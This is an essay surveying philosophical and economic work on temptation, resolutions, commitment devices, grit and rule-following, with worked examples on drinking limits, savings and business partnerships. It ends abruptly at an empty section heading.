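Suppose that in the morning Tom prefers two glasses to staying at home, and staying at home to four glasses. At ten that night he prefers four glasses to two, and two to having stayed at home. The next day he has his morning preferences again. In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017), Thoma analyses a case with this structure, about a person watching television during a coffee break.

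If Tom always acts on his current preferences, and knows that he does, he will stay at home, because he can see that going to the party means drinking four glasses, and in the morning he prefers none to four. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice. Yet in the morning, at ten o'clock and the next day, he prefers two glasses to staying at home. By acting on his preferences at every moment, he gets an evening that he always likes less than another he could have had.

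The philosopher Edward McClennen's alternative is resolute choice, which means picking the best plan at the start and then carrying it out. He thinks this is rational when it leaves the person at least as well off as sophisticated choice would, judged by their preferences at each point in time. It resembles a bargain that benefits everyone. Tom gets the moderate evening he wanted in the morning, and at ten o'clock he is at least at a party.

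The argument works only if Tom could have stayed at home. If the party is at his house, then without a resolution he would drink four glasses, which is what he likes best at ten o'clock. Keeping to two would make him worse off by his preferences at that time, so no bargain would benefit him then. Many temptations are like this, because people can't avoid every meal or every free evening.

Even when there is a gain to share, Tom's earlier and later selves are odd parties to a bargain. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017) objects that the self who made the decision that morning is no longer around to respond if the later self breaks it. Thoma adds that the bargain fails however we think of the two selves. If they are like separate people, Tom at ten o'clock never agreed to anything, like a farmer who comes back from a break to find that a neighbour has harvested the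 rest of his field, hoping for help in return. If they are one person, he has changed his mind, and there is no point in keeping a bargain for the sake of someone who no longer wants what it provides.

Another philosopher, David Gauthier, points out that even at ten o'clock Tom may want to stop at two glasses at next week's party. That might seem to be a reason for him to adopt a general policy of stopping, but Thoma replies that at ten o'clock he would most like a policy of stopping at every party except this one. Resolute choice explains well why Tom would benefit from being able to keep his limit, but less well why he should keep it once he wants to break it.

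### Planning, and what Tom will think tomorrow

Bratman starts from the fact that people make plans and build on them. Plans make long projects possible because they let people treat some questions as settled. Someone who has decided to study law, for example, can choose courses and find somewhere to live without reconsidering that decision each morning.

He then considers a drinker much like Tom. If Tom stops at two glasses, he acts against his evaluation at the time, so he hardly seems to be governing his own conduct. If he drinks on, he doesn't follow his plan, so he isn't governing himself over time either. Bratman's solution is that people who plan normally care, for its own sake, about governing their own lives over time. Tom still has this concern at ten o'clock, and stopping would serve it. That may be enough to make stopping the better choice by his standards at that moment, but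 not always, since his other concerns can outweigh it.

Because this seems to support sticking to any plan, however foolish, Bratman also looks ahead to what he calls "plan's end", when the person will look back on what they did. Tomorrow Tom will be glad if he stopped and will regret it if he didn't, so stopping fits with his attitudes both before and after the party. Later regret can also count against following through. In the toxin puzzle, someone earns a reward just for intending to drink something that will make them ill, and would later regret drinking it.

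The test relies on the person's judgement in hindsight, which is not always their best judgement. Thoma mentions Chrisoula Andreou's example of a woman who makes a well-informed decision to give birth without an epidural, then asks for one during labour. Her preference during labour may reflect what she truly cares about. If she later wishes she had held out, she may have forgotten how bad the pain was. Ann judges investments better on a quiet Sunday because she loses no relevant information by being calm, but a woman who is not in labour lacks some of the most important information about her decision.

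### Refusing to reopen the question

In Holton's own account, strong-willed people succeed mostly by not reconsidering their resolutions. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* distinguishes reconsidering a resolution from rehearsing it. Tom rehearses his limit if he reminds himself at ten o'clock that he is stopping at two, and perhaps why. He reconsiders it if he treats the matter as open until he has thought it through again. Holton compares reconsidering to taking the bolts out of a sluice gate. You may only mean to feel the force of the water, but once the bolts are out you can't hold it back.

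If Tom manages this, he never forms a considered judgement in favour of a third glass, so he has none to overrule. He may want the drink, and even see some reason to have it, without working out what he would do if he were deciding afresh.

Holton cites the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments with young children, who could have one cookie whenever they rang a bell, or two if they waited for an adult to return. Children who could see the two cookies they would get for waiting did far worse than those who couldn't see any reward, and so did children who could see the one. The best at waiting covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and one managed to fall asleep. Holton thinks seeing the cookies made the children reconsider. That is plausible, but they may also have wanted the cookies more when they could see them, with no change in what they thought best.

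*We don't torture*, a later article by Holton (2017), applies the idea to morality. Both George W. Bush and Barack Obama said that America does not torture, but Holton takes Bush to have been stating a fact and Obama to have been expressing a resolve. Moral resolutions of this kind help people overcome the rationalisations that temptation produces. An interrogator who has resolved never to torture does not have to find the flaw in each new argument for doing it.

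Bratman objects that people often do reconsider. Once Tom has thought about the third glass and decided in favour of it, it is too late to advise him not to think about it. Others object that refusing to think is itself an epistemic failing. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton says that a resolution pairs an intention to do something with a second intention that protects the first from judgement shift. Liberman argues that temptation can undermine the second intention just as easily. If Tom can talk himself out of stopping at two, he can also talk himself out of his intention not to discuss it.

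Holton gives a partial answer in the earlier paper. People told not to think of the number two can't help thinking of it, but they can easily obey an instruction not to do a long multiplication, because that takes several deliberate steps. Revising a resolution may be more like the multiplication. Tom can't stop the idea of another drink from occurring to him, but he can avoid building a case for it. This makes his second intention easier to keep than the first, though it won't help if he has already built the case.

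### Does the morning's decision matter at ten o'clock?

All these accounts allow something outside Tom's current state of mind to affect what he should do now. Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss instead defend time-slice rationality, the view that what is rational for a person at a given moment depends only on their attitudes at that moment. The view's main attraction, according to *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem* (Doody, 2019), is that acting rationally seems to mean doing what makes most sense from your own perspective, and what you believed or wanted last week is not part of your perspective now. On Hedden's version, your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should affect you only in the way your beliefs about other people's attitudes do. So if Tom wants a third glass at ten o'clock, considering everything he now cares about, it is rational for him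 to have one.

One objection is that people who live like this can end up badly off. In Doody's example, you pay a nickel to swap your banana for an apple and then another nickel to swap back, so you end up with the same banana and ten cents less. That looks irrational, even if you wanted each swap at the time. But Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, rejects arguments that draw conclusions about which beliefs and preferences are rational from how rational people would behave over time. Doody's explanation for why the swaps look irrational is that people are deeply social, so they can't help wanting to tell a flattering and believable story about their lives, and swapping back makes the story worse. Since they have this desire now, time-slice rationality can take it into account. It gives Tom a reason to stop at two if he would like to be someone who keeps his resolutions.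 The reason may be weak, though, and if his friends admire heavy drinkers, he may want to tell them a different story.

Some philosophers instead argue that making a resolution creates a reason that lasts until the time to act. Bales and Handfield (2021) defend a view of this kind, and Sun (2023), in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, compares resolutions with promises. If they are right, Tom's resolution gives him a reason at ten o'clock that he would not otherwise have, and it can be rational for him to act on it even though he now judges that a third glass would be better. Critics worry that people could then give themselves a reason to do something pointless just by resolving to do it, a worry Sun tries to answer. The comparison with promises is also weak in one respect, because the person who receives a promise can usually release the person who made it, and Tom, who is in both positions,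 would willingly release himself at ten o'clock.

*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) relies less on the past. It suggests that disagreement between your tempted and resolute selves can undermine the tempted self's judgement, much as a warning about altitude undermines Aisha's answer. Bratman doubts appeals to agreement over time, because at the party Tom will think that his earlier and later judgements are the mistaken ones. But suppose Tom knows that he has decided at 50 parties that a third glass would be a good idea, and that on 45 of the mornings after he thought it had been a bad one. If his morning judgements are usually right, his present judgement is probably wrong. He has this evidence at ten o'clock, so even Hedden can agree that he should use it.

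The record helps if Tom has misjudged something, such as whether he will sleep badly or start an argument, but not if he foresees all this accurately and just cares less about it. Thoma thinks that whether he should stop then depends on whether his underlying desires have changed. If he wants to be fit for work tomorrow as much as ever, and has only lost sight of that in wanting a drink, he should stop because stopping gets him what he really wants, and he needs no special theory of resolutions. But if his underlying desires have changed, Thoma thinks Gauthier's and McClennen's arguments fail.

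That seems right, so a limit can be good for Tom's life as a whole even if he has no reason to stick to it at ten o'clock. In that case, his best protection is to do something in the morning that will make a third glass hard to get.

### How much freedom should a commitment leave?

Removing every option but one would protect Tom from temptation, but it would also stop him from responding to anything he learned later. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2005), the economists Amador, Werning and Angeletos work out the best compromise for someone who expects both to learn something useful and to be tempted.

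A saver has to divide a sum of money between spending now, c, and saving for later, k. How much the saver needs to spend now is uncertain in advance, and a number θ measures it, with an average of 1. Before learning θ, the saver wants the choice to maximise

θU(c) + W(k),

where U and W are the values of spending now and of having savings later. But when the time comes, the saver will maximise

θU(c) + βW(k),

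where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 1 there is no temptation, and the lower it is, the less the saver will care about the future at the moment of choice. Only the saver ever observes θ. If other people could check it, a contract could simply say how much to save for each level of need, and temptation would do no harm. Since they can't, a rule that allowed more spending "in cases of real need" would let the tempted saver claim to be in need every time. All the saver can do in advance is to decide which ways of dividing the money will remain possible.

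For example, suppose the saver has £900, θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, β is 0.8, and U and W are logarithms, so an extra pound matters less the more the saver has. The table shows how much the saver would put away.

| Current need (θ) | Best saving, as judged in advance | Saving with no rule | Saving with a £400 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £600 | £554 | £554 |
| 1 | £450 | £400 | £400 |
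| 1.25 | £400 | £351 | £400 |
| 1.5 | £360 | £313 | £400 |

Even the greatest need would only justify reducing savings to £360. If the saver wants to save less than that, temptation must be at least part of the reason, so a £360 minimum can only help. Amador and colleagues prove that the best commitment always includes a minimum, and that it should be somewhat stricter than this. A £360 minimum affects savers whose needs are above 1.2, and all but the neediest of them ought to save more than £360. Raising the minimum a little therefore helps more than it hurts. In this example, the gains and losses balance at £400.

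The choices of people who save more than the minimum are harder to improve. Someone with a need of 0.5 will save £554 when £600 would be better. But £554 is what a person with no temptation and a need of 0.625 ought to save, so a rule against saving £554 would sometimes forbid the right amount. Leaving such people free lets them respond to their needs, but it also allows some overspending.

Compared with always saving the ideal amount, saving £450 whatever happens in effect wastes about £10 of the £900, complete freedom wastes about £5.50, and the £400 minimum wastes about £3. The minimum is still wrong in some cases, since it makes a person with a need of 1.5 save £40 too much.

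Stronger temptation calls for a stricter rule. If β falls to 0.7, the best minimum rises to about £418. If it falls to 0.5, the best minimum is £450 and nobody wants to save more, so the rule in effect fixes how much everyone saves.

The best commitment is just a minimum, with complete freedom above it, if greater needs do not become rare too quickly. More precisely, the quantity (1 − β)θf(θ) + F(θ) must rise with θ for everyone the minimum leaves free, where f(θ) is the density of people with need θ and F(θ) is the share with that need or less. The condition holds in the example, and for almost any distribution of needs if temptation is weak enough. When it fails, the saver can do better by also removing some options above the minimum. Suppose the rule forbids saving between £450 and £500. People who would have chosen an amount in between must save either more or less than they wanted. If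 most of them have needs near the low end for this group, more will move up to £500 than down to £450, and the extra saving can outweigh the loss.

People can set themselves a minimum by putting £400 into an account they can't touch until later. Similarly, Tom can limit himself to two drinks by taking only enough cash for two.

### When people choose their own penalties

This model assumes that savers know how strong their temptation will be. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) ran an experiment with 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines to test how well people choose commitments for themselves. Bank staff visited them, helped them plan how to save for expenses such as school fees or house repairs, and offered them a free ordinary account. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could also open an account that committed them to regular deposits. Those who opened one set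 their own penalty, of at least 150 or 250 pesos, and lost it to charity if they fell three deposits behind.

Of the 423 people who received this offer, 114 (27%) accepted. The offer increased savings at the bank by an average of 429 pesos per person, about three days' wages, after subtracting penalties and including those who declined. But 55% of those who opened an account defaulted, and most of them paid a penalty of around a day's wage. More than half of the defaulters made no deposits after the first. About 80% of clients had chosen the lowest penalty allowed.

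John suggests that many people underestimated their temptation and chose penalties too small to work. Suppose saving costs 100 now and brings 140 later. Someone who, when the time comes, values the later benefit at half will see it as worth 70, and will save only if the penalty for not saving is at least 30. If they expect to value it at 65%, or 91, they will think a penalty of 10 is enough. They will then fail to save and pay the 10 as well, leaving them worse off than with no commitment.

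Bad luck does not explain the timing of the defaults. In a later survey, clients reported emergencies such as illness or flood damage at about 3% a week, whereas defaults were concentrated at the very beginning. Other mistakes, such as expecting too much income or giving in to a persuasive salesperson, are harder to rule out. John found that people whose answers showed both a bias toward the present and an awareness of being tempted were less likely to open the account, and chose higher penalties if they did. That fits the explanation, but the measures were rough and only about a hundred people had accounts.

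Other commitments have similar problems. John also offered some participants an account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a date or an amount they chose. Although 42% accepted, 79% of those who did never made a second deposit. In an earlier Philippine study that John cites, smokers deposited money in an account and would lose it if they failed a nicotine test six months later, and 66% failed. Offering the account still raised the share who quit by 3 percentage points. By contrast, data-entry workers who chose contracts with a penalty for low output met their targets 97% of the time. The researchers had set a large penalty in advance, and the workers chose modest targets.

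So people can be right that they need a commitment and still choose a bad one. The 45% who completed their savings plans seem to have chosen well, and two-thirds of them signed up again. The rest probably chose commitments that were too weak because of the same overconfidence that made them need one.

### When a personal rule becomes too strict

Nobody else enforces most personal rules. If Tom breaks his by having a third glass, nobody will fine him. The psychologist George Ainslie thinks that people enforce such rules by treating each choice as a test case. Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* says that for this to work, a smoker would have to believe that they will give up for good if they resist the next cigarette and will never give up if they smoke it. Holton doubts that reasonable people would believe both, since many smokers give up only after several failed attempts.

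The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole developed a less extreme version in *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004). In their model, people are unsure how much willpower they have and try to infer it from their past behaviour. They remember what they did better than how they felt or why they did it. A lapse therefore makes them less confident that they can resist temptation in future, and less willing to try. Fear of setting such a precedent can keep them to a rule without any outside penalty.

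Fear of seeming weak to themselves can also make people keep a rule when an exception would be harmless in itself. Suppose Tom is at his sister's wedding, and a third drink would be harmless and worth 5 to him. He expects that in a few months he will remember breaking his limit but not that he had a good reason, and that this would reduce his chance of keeping the limit for the rest of the year from 80% to 70%. If keeping it is worth 100, the drink reduces the expected value of his limit by 10, which is more than the 5 he would gain, so he is right to refuse it. Bénabou and Tirole use this reasoning to explain the compulsive behaviour of people such as misers and workaholics, who are so afraid of seeming weak to themselves that they treat even trivial choices as tests of willpower.

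In this model, Tom is too strict because he doesn't trust his memory of his excuses, so he could safely relax the rule by allowing exceptions that are easy to remember and hard to invent. If his limit is "two glasses, except at family weddings", he can have a third glass at a family wedding and still know next spring that he kept his rule.

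## Keeping to a long project when the evidence turns discouraging

Tom's rule protects him from a change in what he wants. A novelist with twenty rejection letters may want to be published as much as ever but now think it less likely. If she follows the rule "don't give up because of early bad news", she will carry on even when she thinks her chances are too low to justify it.

This rule seems to conflict with Good's theorem that free evidence can't make a rational person's choices worse on average. The rejections are free evidence, so anyone who defends the rule has to explain why the person receiving them shouldn't lower her estimate and act on it.

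### Committing before the evidence is in

Buchak (2012), in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, looks at people who choose to act without waiting for more evidence. In one example, a husband finds an envelope that he knows will show whether his wife has been unfaithful. If he has faith in her, he leaves it shut, even if he is far from certain that she has been faithful. For Buchak, having faith in a claim means taking a risk on it and preferring to commit before seeing further evidence. The claim can be religious, or it can be that a friend will keep a secret or that a van will start.

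Buchak (2017), in *Faith and steadfastness in the face of counter-evidence*, adds that faithful people would also follow through if they came across discouraging evidence without looking for it. This matters most for marriages, degrees and moral causes, which last so long that some misleadingly discouraging evidence is likely even when all is well.

In Buchak's main example, Mary is choosing a business partner. She is 90% confident that her old colleague Andy is honest, but he is under investigation for fraud. Partnering with him is worth 9 if he is innocent and −1 if he is guilty, while a safe alternative, Bob, is worth 7. The investigators sometimes make mistakes. In 1,000 cases like this one, Mary would expect:

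| | Andy is innocent | Andy is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Report clears him | 800 | 80 |
| Report finds against him | 100 | 20 |

If the report finds against Andy, he is still 83% likely to be innocent, since that is true in 100 of the 120 cases.

Mary also dislikes risk. To represent this, Buchak uses risk-weighted expected utility. List the possible outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The value of an option is then

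u(x₁) + Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ r(pᵢ + … + pₙ) × [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)].

This formula starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Mary's r(p) is p², so a 90% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 0.81. Choosing Andy and staying with him is worth −1 + 0.9² × 10, or 7.10, to her. The table compares her options, assuming she loses nothing by waiting for the report.

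| Plan | Ordinary average | Value to Mary |
|---|---|---|
| Choose Andy and stay, whatever the report says | 8.00 | 7.10 |
| Choose Andy only if the report clears him | 7.96 | 7.05 |
| Choose Bob | 7.00 | 7.00 |

Mary's best plan is to choose Andy and ignore the report. But if the report is bad, staying with him will be worth only 5.94 to her, and she will want to switch to Bob. This conflict could not arise for someone who maximises ordinary expected utility. It arises for Mary because she cares especially about the worst outcomes of the plan as a whole. The chance of disaster is 10% when she makes the plan but 17% after a bad report, which is high enough to make her prefer Bob.

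Mary's commitment keeps her from making a switch that is worse on average. In the 120 cases with a bad report, switching to Bob loses 2 in each of the 100 where Andy is innocent and saves 8 in each of the 20 where he is guilty, for a net loss of 40. Someone who went by averages would stay with Andy after a bad report without needing a rule, but Mary needs one because her caution would make her leave. The same holds for any risk-avoidant person facing a choice with this structure. Caution gives extra weight to the disasters that leaving would prevent, so if even a cautious person prefers in advance to stay, staying must also be better on average.

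### What the argument needs

Mary has to be fairly confident in Andy to begin with, and a bad report has to be strong enough to change her mind but far from conclusive. If better investigators found against 80 of the 100 guilty Andys and only 40 of the 900 innocent ones, waiting for the report would be worth about 8.16 to her, well above 7.10. If a bad report would hardly move her, she could read it and carry on, so the commitment would make no difference.

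Buchak's remaining condition is that the person either loses something by delaying or is risk-avoidant. Suppose Mary goes by averages, and the report would find against 60 of the guilty Andys and 90 of the innocent ones. Waiting for it would gain her 300 over the 1,000 cases. But if she loses 0.5 from the delay whenever she ends up with an innocent Andy, she loses 405 in all, and she should choose him at once.

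That justifies starting without the report, but not staying after she has seen it. If a copy arrives the next day and she can still switch without penalty, she no longer has a delay to avoid, and by her own averages she should go to Bob. Of Buchak's two alternatives, only risk-avoidance supports keeping the commitment once she has the bad news.

It is harder to say whether Mary should then stay. Staying doesn't require her to deceive herself, because she lowers her confidence in Andy to 83% and keeps only her action fixed. Buchak thinks that Mary may rationally decide from either her earlier or her later point of view, and that neither is better. People who always follow the later one will seldom finish a long and risky project, since at some point they will probably be discouraged enough to stop. If Mary regards her own caution as a weakness, she has a good reason to stay. But if she thinks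 it is right to care so much about disasters, staying looks much like Tom keeping a limit that no longer serves anything he wants.

Mary could avoid the problem by attaching a penalty to leaving. After a bad report she values Bob at 7 and Andy at 5.94, so a penalty of more than 1.06 would keep her with Andy. Buchak suggests that creating such a penalty is one use of public vows. Mary should still break the commitment if she gets conclusive proof of fraud, and she may have reason to if she learns something she never expected.

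### Asking for stronger evidence

Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, doubt that people starting something hard can foresee enough to make such a commitment. A new doctoral student knows that the work will be difficult, but not how difficult or what she will have to give up, so she can't include these things in a calculation at the outset. They also object that someone who disregards bad results won't learn how to improve. That objection is weaker, because Buchak's faithful person may use evidence for any purpose except deciding whether to go on. A runner, for example, can study her slow times to plan her training. But the worry about foresight is serious, since Mary's calculation depended on knowing how often investigators are wrong.

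Morton and Paul think that people often abandon hard goals because they lose confidence, and that willpower is only part of what keeps others going. They give the example of a student who gets a poor grade on a paper she worked hard on, misses deadlines, and waits longer than she expected for her advisers' comments. Each of these is real evidence that she may not finish. Morton and Paul ask how much such evidence she needs before concluding that she probably won't.

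They call this amount her evidential threshold, and argue that it may reasonably rise when she commits herself to a goal. An undergraduate choosing between several subjects can rule out English after one disastrous paper. Once she has chosen physics, one disastrous exam should not be enough to make her think she can't do it. An observer with nothing at stake has no reason to raise the threshold, so the student and the observer may disagree about her prospects without either being irrational.

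On this account, the rule changes what the physics student believes as well as what she does. Mary stays with Andy while admitting that the news is bad, but the student goes on thinking that she will probably succeed, and that belief makes it sensible to continue. Morton and Paul prefer this to having one estimate for predicting and a more hopeful one for acting, which they compare to keeping two sets of books. Someone who believes a ladder is unsafe should not climb it on the assumption that it is sound, and spending years on a failing project can also be a serious mistake. *Hope as a Source of Grit* (2021) takes the other side and defends hope as something that can keep people going.

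### How this differs from wishful thinking

Morton and Paul hold that evidence about a distant result often leaves room for more than one reasonable opinion. Accuracy and other concerns about truth determine which ways of responding to evidence are acceptable, and only then may a person choose one of those because it helps them persevere. They don't allow wishful thinking, which is believing something because it would be nice if it were true.

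Unlike a wishful thinker, the student keeps track of her bad results and changes how she works because of them. If the bad results continue, she will eventually cross her threshold and lower her expectations sharply. She also needs more evidence than an observer would before good news raises her confidence. A commitment doesn't cancel what a person already knew. An adult who has tried many times and never run a mile in under ten minutes can't resolve to become a world-class runner and then demand fresh proof that it won't happen.

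The argument depends on how far reasonable estimates can differ given the evidence. Suppose 30 out of every 100 students with her record go on to finish. If all 100 think they are 60% likely to finish, they are badly wrong as a group, even if none of them is thinking wishfully. Morton and Paul reply that figures about other people are relevant but don't settle what will happen in one's own case. That is true, but the managers who overruled a hiring test could have said the same. A raised threshold is easiest to defend when nobody has a good record of similar cases.

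*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) raises another difficulty, which is that a person may weigh the same evidence differently before and after making a commitment. An exam result that would have put the student off physics last spring hardly affects her opinion this spring, though it is equally good evidence of her ability. Morton and Paul can answer that she now has more to lose by despairing too soon. That is a good reason to be slow to quit, but it is less clearly a reason to think she will pass.

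She may also have a good reason to delay quitting that doesn't depend on optimism. Suppose she accepts that her chance of finishing is 30%. Finishing is worth 10, failing 0, and leaving for law school 4. Going on to the end is worth 3 on average, which is less than leaving now. Suppose also that one more term would show for certain whether she can finish, and that law school would still be open if she can't. If we subtract 0.5 for the burden of the extra term, staying for it is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 − 0.5, or 5.3. She should stay, and she can do so while believing exactly what her evidence supports. A rule of giving a project one more term after bad news would help people who compare only quitting now with going on to the end.

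### Persisting too long

That calculation is useful only if she leaves when the extra term goes badly. People who have already given years to a project may find leaving hard, and may treat those years as a reason to continue even though they can't get them back either way. Economists call this the sunk cost fallacy. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, whom Buchak cites, argues that it can be rational to finish something so that past efforts will not have been in vain. But if a person gives this reason more weight with every year they put in, it can keep them going longest in the projects to which they have already given the most.

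Stories of success against the odds make persistence look better than it is. As Morton and Paul point out, many more people had similar evidence, carried on and failed. They also think people's persistence should depend on what they would lose by failing. A student from a wealthy family can fail a course and take it again, while a student with little money may lose their funding and have to leave college. Heiner's condition also implies that the bigger the loss a student avoids by quitting in time, the weaker the evidence needed to justify quitting.

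Morton and Paul repeat a story from the psychologist Claude Steele about a hard chemistry course at Princeton that students need for medical school. Advisers told struggling students to drop it and take it later or elsewhere. According to one adviser, most white and Asian students agreed, while black students more often stayed on and often got low grades that hurt their chances of getting into medical school. This is one person's impression, but Morton and Paul also cite research by the epidemiologist Sherman James, who found worse health among determined, hard-working people under severe stress from, for example, money trouble and discrimination. They therefore worry about schools that teach perseverance to poor children based on research done mostly on better-off ones.

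### Levitt's coin tosses

To find out whether people generally quit too late, a researcher would have to make some of them quit at random. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) came close to this. In 2013 the economist set up a website where people who could not make a decision could settle it with a coin toss. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship. Others were about smaller matters, such as dyeing one's hair. Levitt surveyed the participants two and six months later.

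After two months, 63% of people had made the choice their coin toss came up for, compared with the 50% or so expected by chance if everyone had ignored the coin. For important decisions, the figure was 56%. People whose toss came up for an important change were about 11 percentage points more likely to make it than people whose toss came up against it.

Levitt found that undecided people told by a coin toss to make an important change were happier six months later than those told not to. Their choice should have made little difference on average if they were good judges of their own interests. Levitt's 2016 version of *Heads or Tails* estimates that, for those the coin swayed, making an important change raised happiness by about one standard deviation, a very large effect. Quitting a job and ending a relationship both had large benefits. After two months, the effect of important changes was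 too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and smaller changes had no clear effect at two or six months.

The size of the estimate depends on a calculation that magnifies small differences. Suppose 100 people get heads, 100 get tails, and 11 more people in the heads group than in the tails group make the change. If the heads group is happier by 0.2 points on average, or 20 points in total, Levitt attributes all 20 to those 11 people, about 1.8 points each. This is correct if the coin affects happiness only by changing what people do. But if anything else makes the two groups' answers differ, the calculation multiplies that difference by about nine too.

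The results might also be biased because many participants never answered the later survey. Levitt could check some of the missing answers, because about 30% of participants had named a friend or relative who could also report what happened. For important decisions, about 86% of participants whose friend or relative said they had followed the coin completed the two-month survey, compared with 80% of those who reportedly had not. Levitt concludes that the coin's influence on behaviour is probably overstated, but sees less reason to expect a strong bias in the happiness results. The participants were also unusual. They tended to be young, male and highly educated, most had come through media connected with Levitt's *Freakonomics* books, and all were willing to consider settling a serious question with a coin.

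*Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020) quotes Levitt's resulting advice to choose change whenever you can't decide. For a student who can't decide whether to leave her doctorate, this is the opposite of a rule against giving up. The experiment gives her some reason to suspect that she is too reluctant to leave. But Levitt's important changes also included going back to school, starting a business and having a child, so the overall result partly reflects people who were slow to begin long projects. And six months after leaving a doctorate, someone may well be happier but can't yet know what finishing it would have brought.

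## Why follow the rule when you can see it is wrong here?

Anyone who keeps a good rule for long enough will meet a case in which keeping it does harm. Suppose someone makes a thousand promises and would do better by keeping them all than by trusting their own judgement about exceptions, even though 20 of the promises would be better broken. Now suppose they reach one of the 20 and can see that it is one. They already agree that the rule does well on average, so repeating that won't tell them why they should keep this promise.

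Alexander calls this problem the gap. It can be right to adopt a rule without exceptions, because people would misuse an exception more often than they used it well, and still be right to break that rule in a particular case. This is true even of the best rule anyone could have written. Alexander thinks this is the central problem of law, and he accepts the odd consequence that it may be good to punish people who broke good rules for good reasons.

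The philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised a similar difficulty in 1956 for rule utilitarians, who judge an act by whether it follows the rules that do most good when people generally keep them. Smart asked why someone who cares about doing good would keep a rule when they know that breaking it this time would prevent misery, and he called doing so rule worship. He had in mind a person who has worked out the consequences and fully trusts the calculation, but few people should trust their calculations that much. The promise-keeper was right only 27% of the time when they concluded that a promise was better broken. If they allow for this, they will usually conclude that keeping the promise is best, so their judgement will agree with the rule. Smart's charge is hardest to answer when the reasons for breaking the rule are still stronger after every such allowance.

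### Counting the damage to the rule

Someone who thinks it best to break a rule may have left out the harm Moore warned of, that one breach encourages others. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), Schauer describes what he calls rule-sensitive particularism, which takes such effects into account. You judge each case on its merits, but you count the value of having the rule as one of them.

Suppose breaking a promise would do 10 units of good, 6 of direct harm, and 3 more of harm by making people trust promises less. Breaking it would still do 1 unit more good than harm. If nobody will ever find out, the harm to trust may shrink to almost nothing. People who want good results should count this harm, as Smart agreed, but in some cases breaking the rule will still have the better result.

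Almeida Ribeiro (2018), in *Between Legality and Anarchy*, a reply to Alexander, describes Alexander's further worry that this way of deciding works only while most other people follow rules without calculating. If everyone calculates, people rely on the rules less. Each breach then does less damage, so the calculation favours more breaches, and people rely on the rules even less. A person who is bad at recognising exceptions is also probably no better at estimating how much an exception will harm the rule.

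Writing the exception into the rule gives "keep your promises unless it is better, all things considered, to break them", which is never wrong but, as Alexander points out, almost worthless. To apply it, the promise-keeper has to decide whether breaking each promise would be better. They would have done the same with no rule, so they will make the same 49 mistakes.

Some legal systems come close to having such a rule. The Model Penal Code, an influential draft of American criminal law, excuses people who break the law to avoid a greater evil. Alexander (2026), in *A Wonderful Professional Relationship Surpassed Only by a Personal One*, says this amounts to "Don't violate the criminal law unless it's the right thing to do". He thinks it would have much worse results than a list of specific exceptions if people took it literally.

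### A rule that only weighty reasons can defeat

Schauer suggests something between an absolute rule and a rule of thumb, where you follow the rule unless you have a very strong reason not to. He offers this mainly as a description of how American judges decide cases. In *United States v. Locke*, the law required people to file certain papers "before December 31", an obvious drafting error. The plaintiffs filed on December 31, and the Supreme Court held that they were too late. But in *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York court refused to let a murderer inherit from his victim, although the will named him and the law on wills made no exception for murderers. Both decisions make sense if judges treat rules as Schauer describes.

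Postema (1991), in *Positivism, I Presume?*, argues that treating a rule as a presumption amounts to judging case by case. A careful person who judges each case already considers the value of having the rule, so a presumption that reflects this value will lead to the same decisions. If people may weigh the presumption against everything else, it is only a rule of thumb.

In *The Rules of Jurisprudence*, Schauer replies that the weight of a presumption need not depend on the case. Someone may know that she underestimates how easily one breach leads to another, and decide in advance to assign every breach a harm of 10. She will then use that figure even when a breach would be secret and seems harmless. Schauer also imagines officials who must obey their rules unless the result would be as horrific as the crimes behind the Nuremberg trials. They would hardly ever break a rule, so they aren't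 judging each case on its merits.

Schauer seems right that a fixed presumption in favor of a rule can change what people do, but Alexander objects that it doesn't close the gap between what the rule requires and what a person has most reason to do. Suppose the presumption requires people to keep a promise unless breaking it would do at least 10 units more good. Keeping a certain promise would do 20 units of good and breaking it would do 26, counting the effects on trust. The difference is only 6, so the presumption requires the person to keep the promise and do 6 units less good. The threshold of 10 doesn't correspond to any further benefit or harm in this case.

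Following the rule may still be a good policy. Suppose breaking a promise seems best on 100 occasions, by a margin of either 6 or 15. Breaking it gains that amount if the exception is genuine and loses the same amount if not.

| Apparent margin | Occasions | Genuine exceptions | Mistakes | Total result of breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 20 | 40 | −120 |
| 15 | 40 | 30 | 10 | +300 |

Someone who breaks a promise whenever that seems best gains 180 overall compared with never breaking one. They would gain 300 if they broke promises only when doing so seemed better by at least 10, because most of the exceptions that seem only slightly better are mistakes.

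A person who believed the table would not need the presumption. They would know that when breaking a promise seems better by 6, it is worse by 2 on average, so they would no longer think it best. The presumption helps people who forget the table in the heat of the moment or think it doesn't apply to them. But if someone could somehow tell that they were facing one of the 20 genuine exceptions with a margin of 6, keeping the promise would still be worse by 6. Schauer accepts this and says he never meant to close the gap, which he calls "essentially unbridgeable".

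Another problem with a threshold is that people may override the rule whenever they feel strongly about a case, leaving it to decide only trivial ones. Schauer attributes this worry to the legal scholar Margaret Radin and largely agrees with it. He says Supreme Court justices have tended to follow the plain wording of a law in technical disputes, but hardly at all in cases about affirmative action or sex discrimination. He adds that rewards and penalties can make people follow a rule even when they have strong views.

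### Exclusion, punishment and commitment

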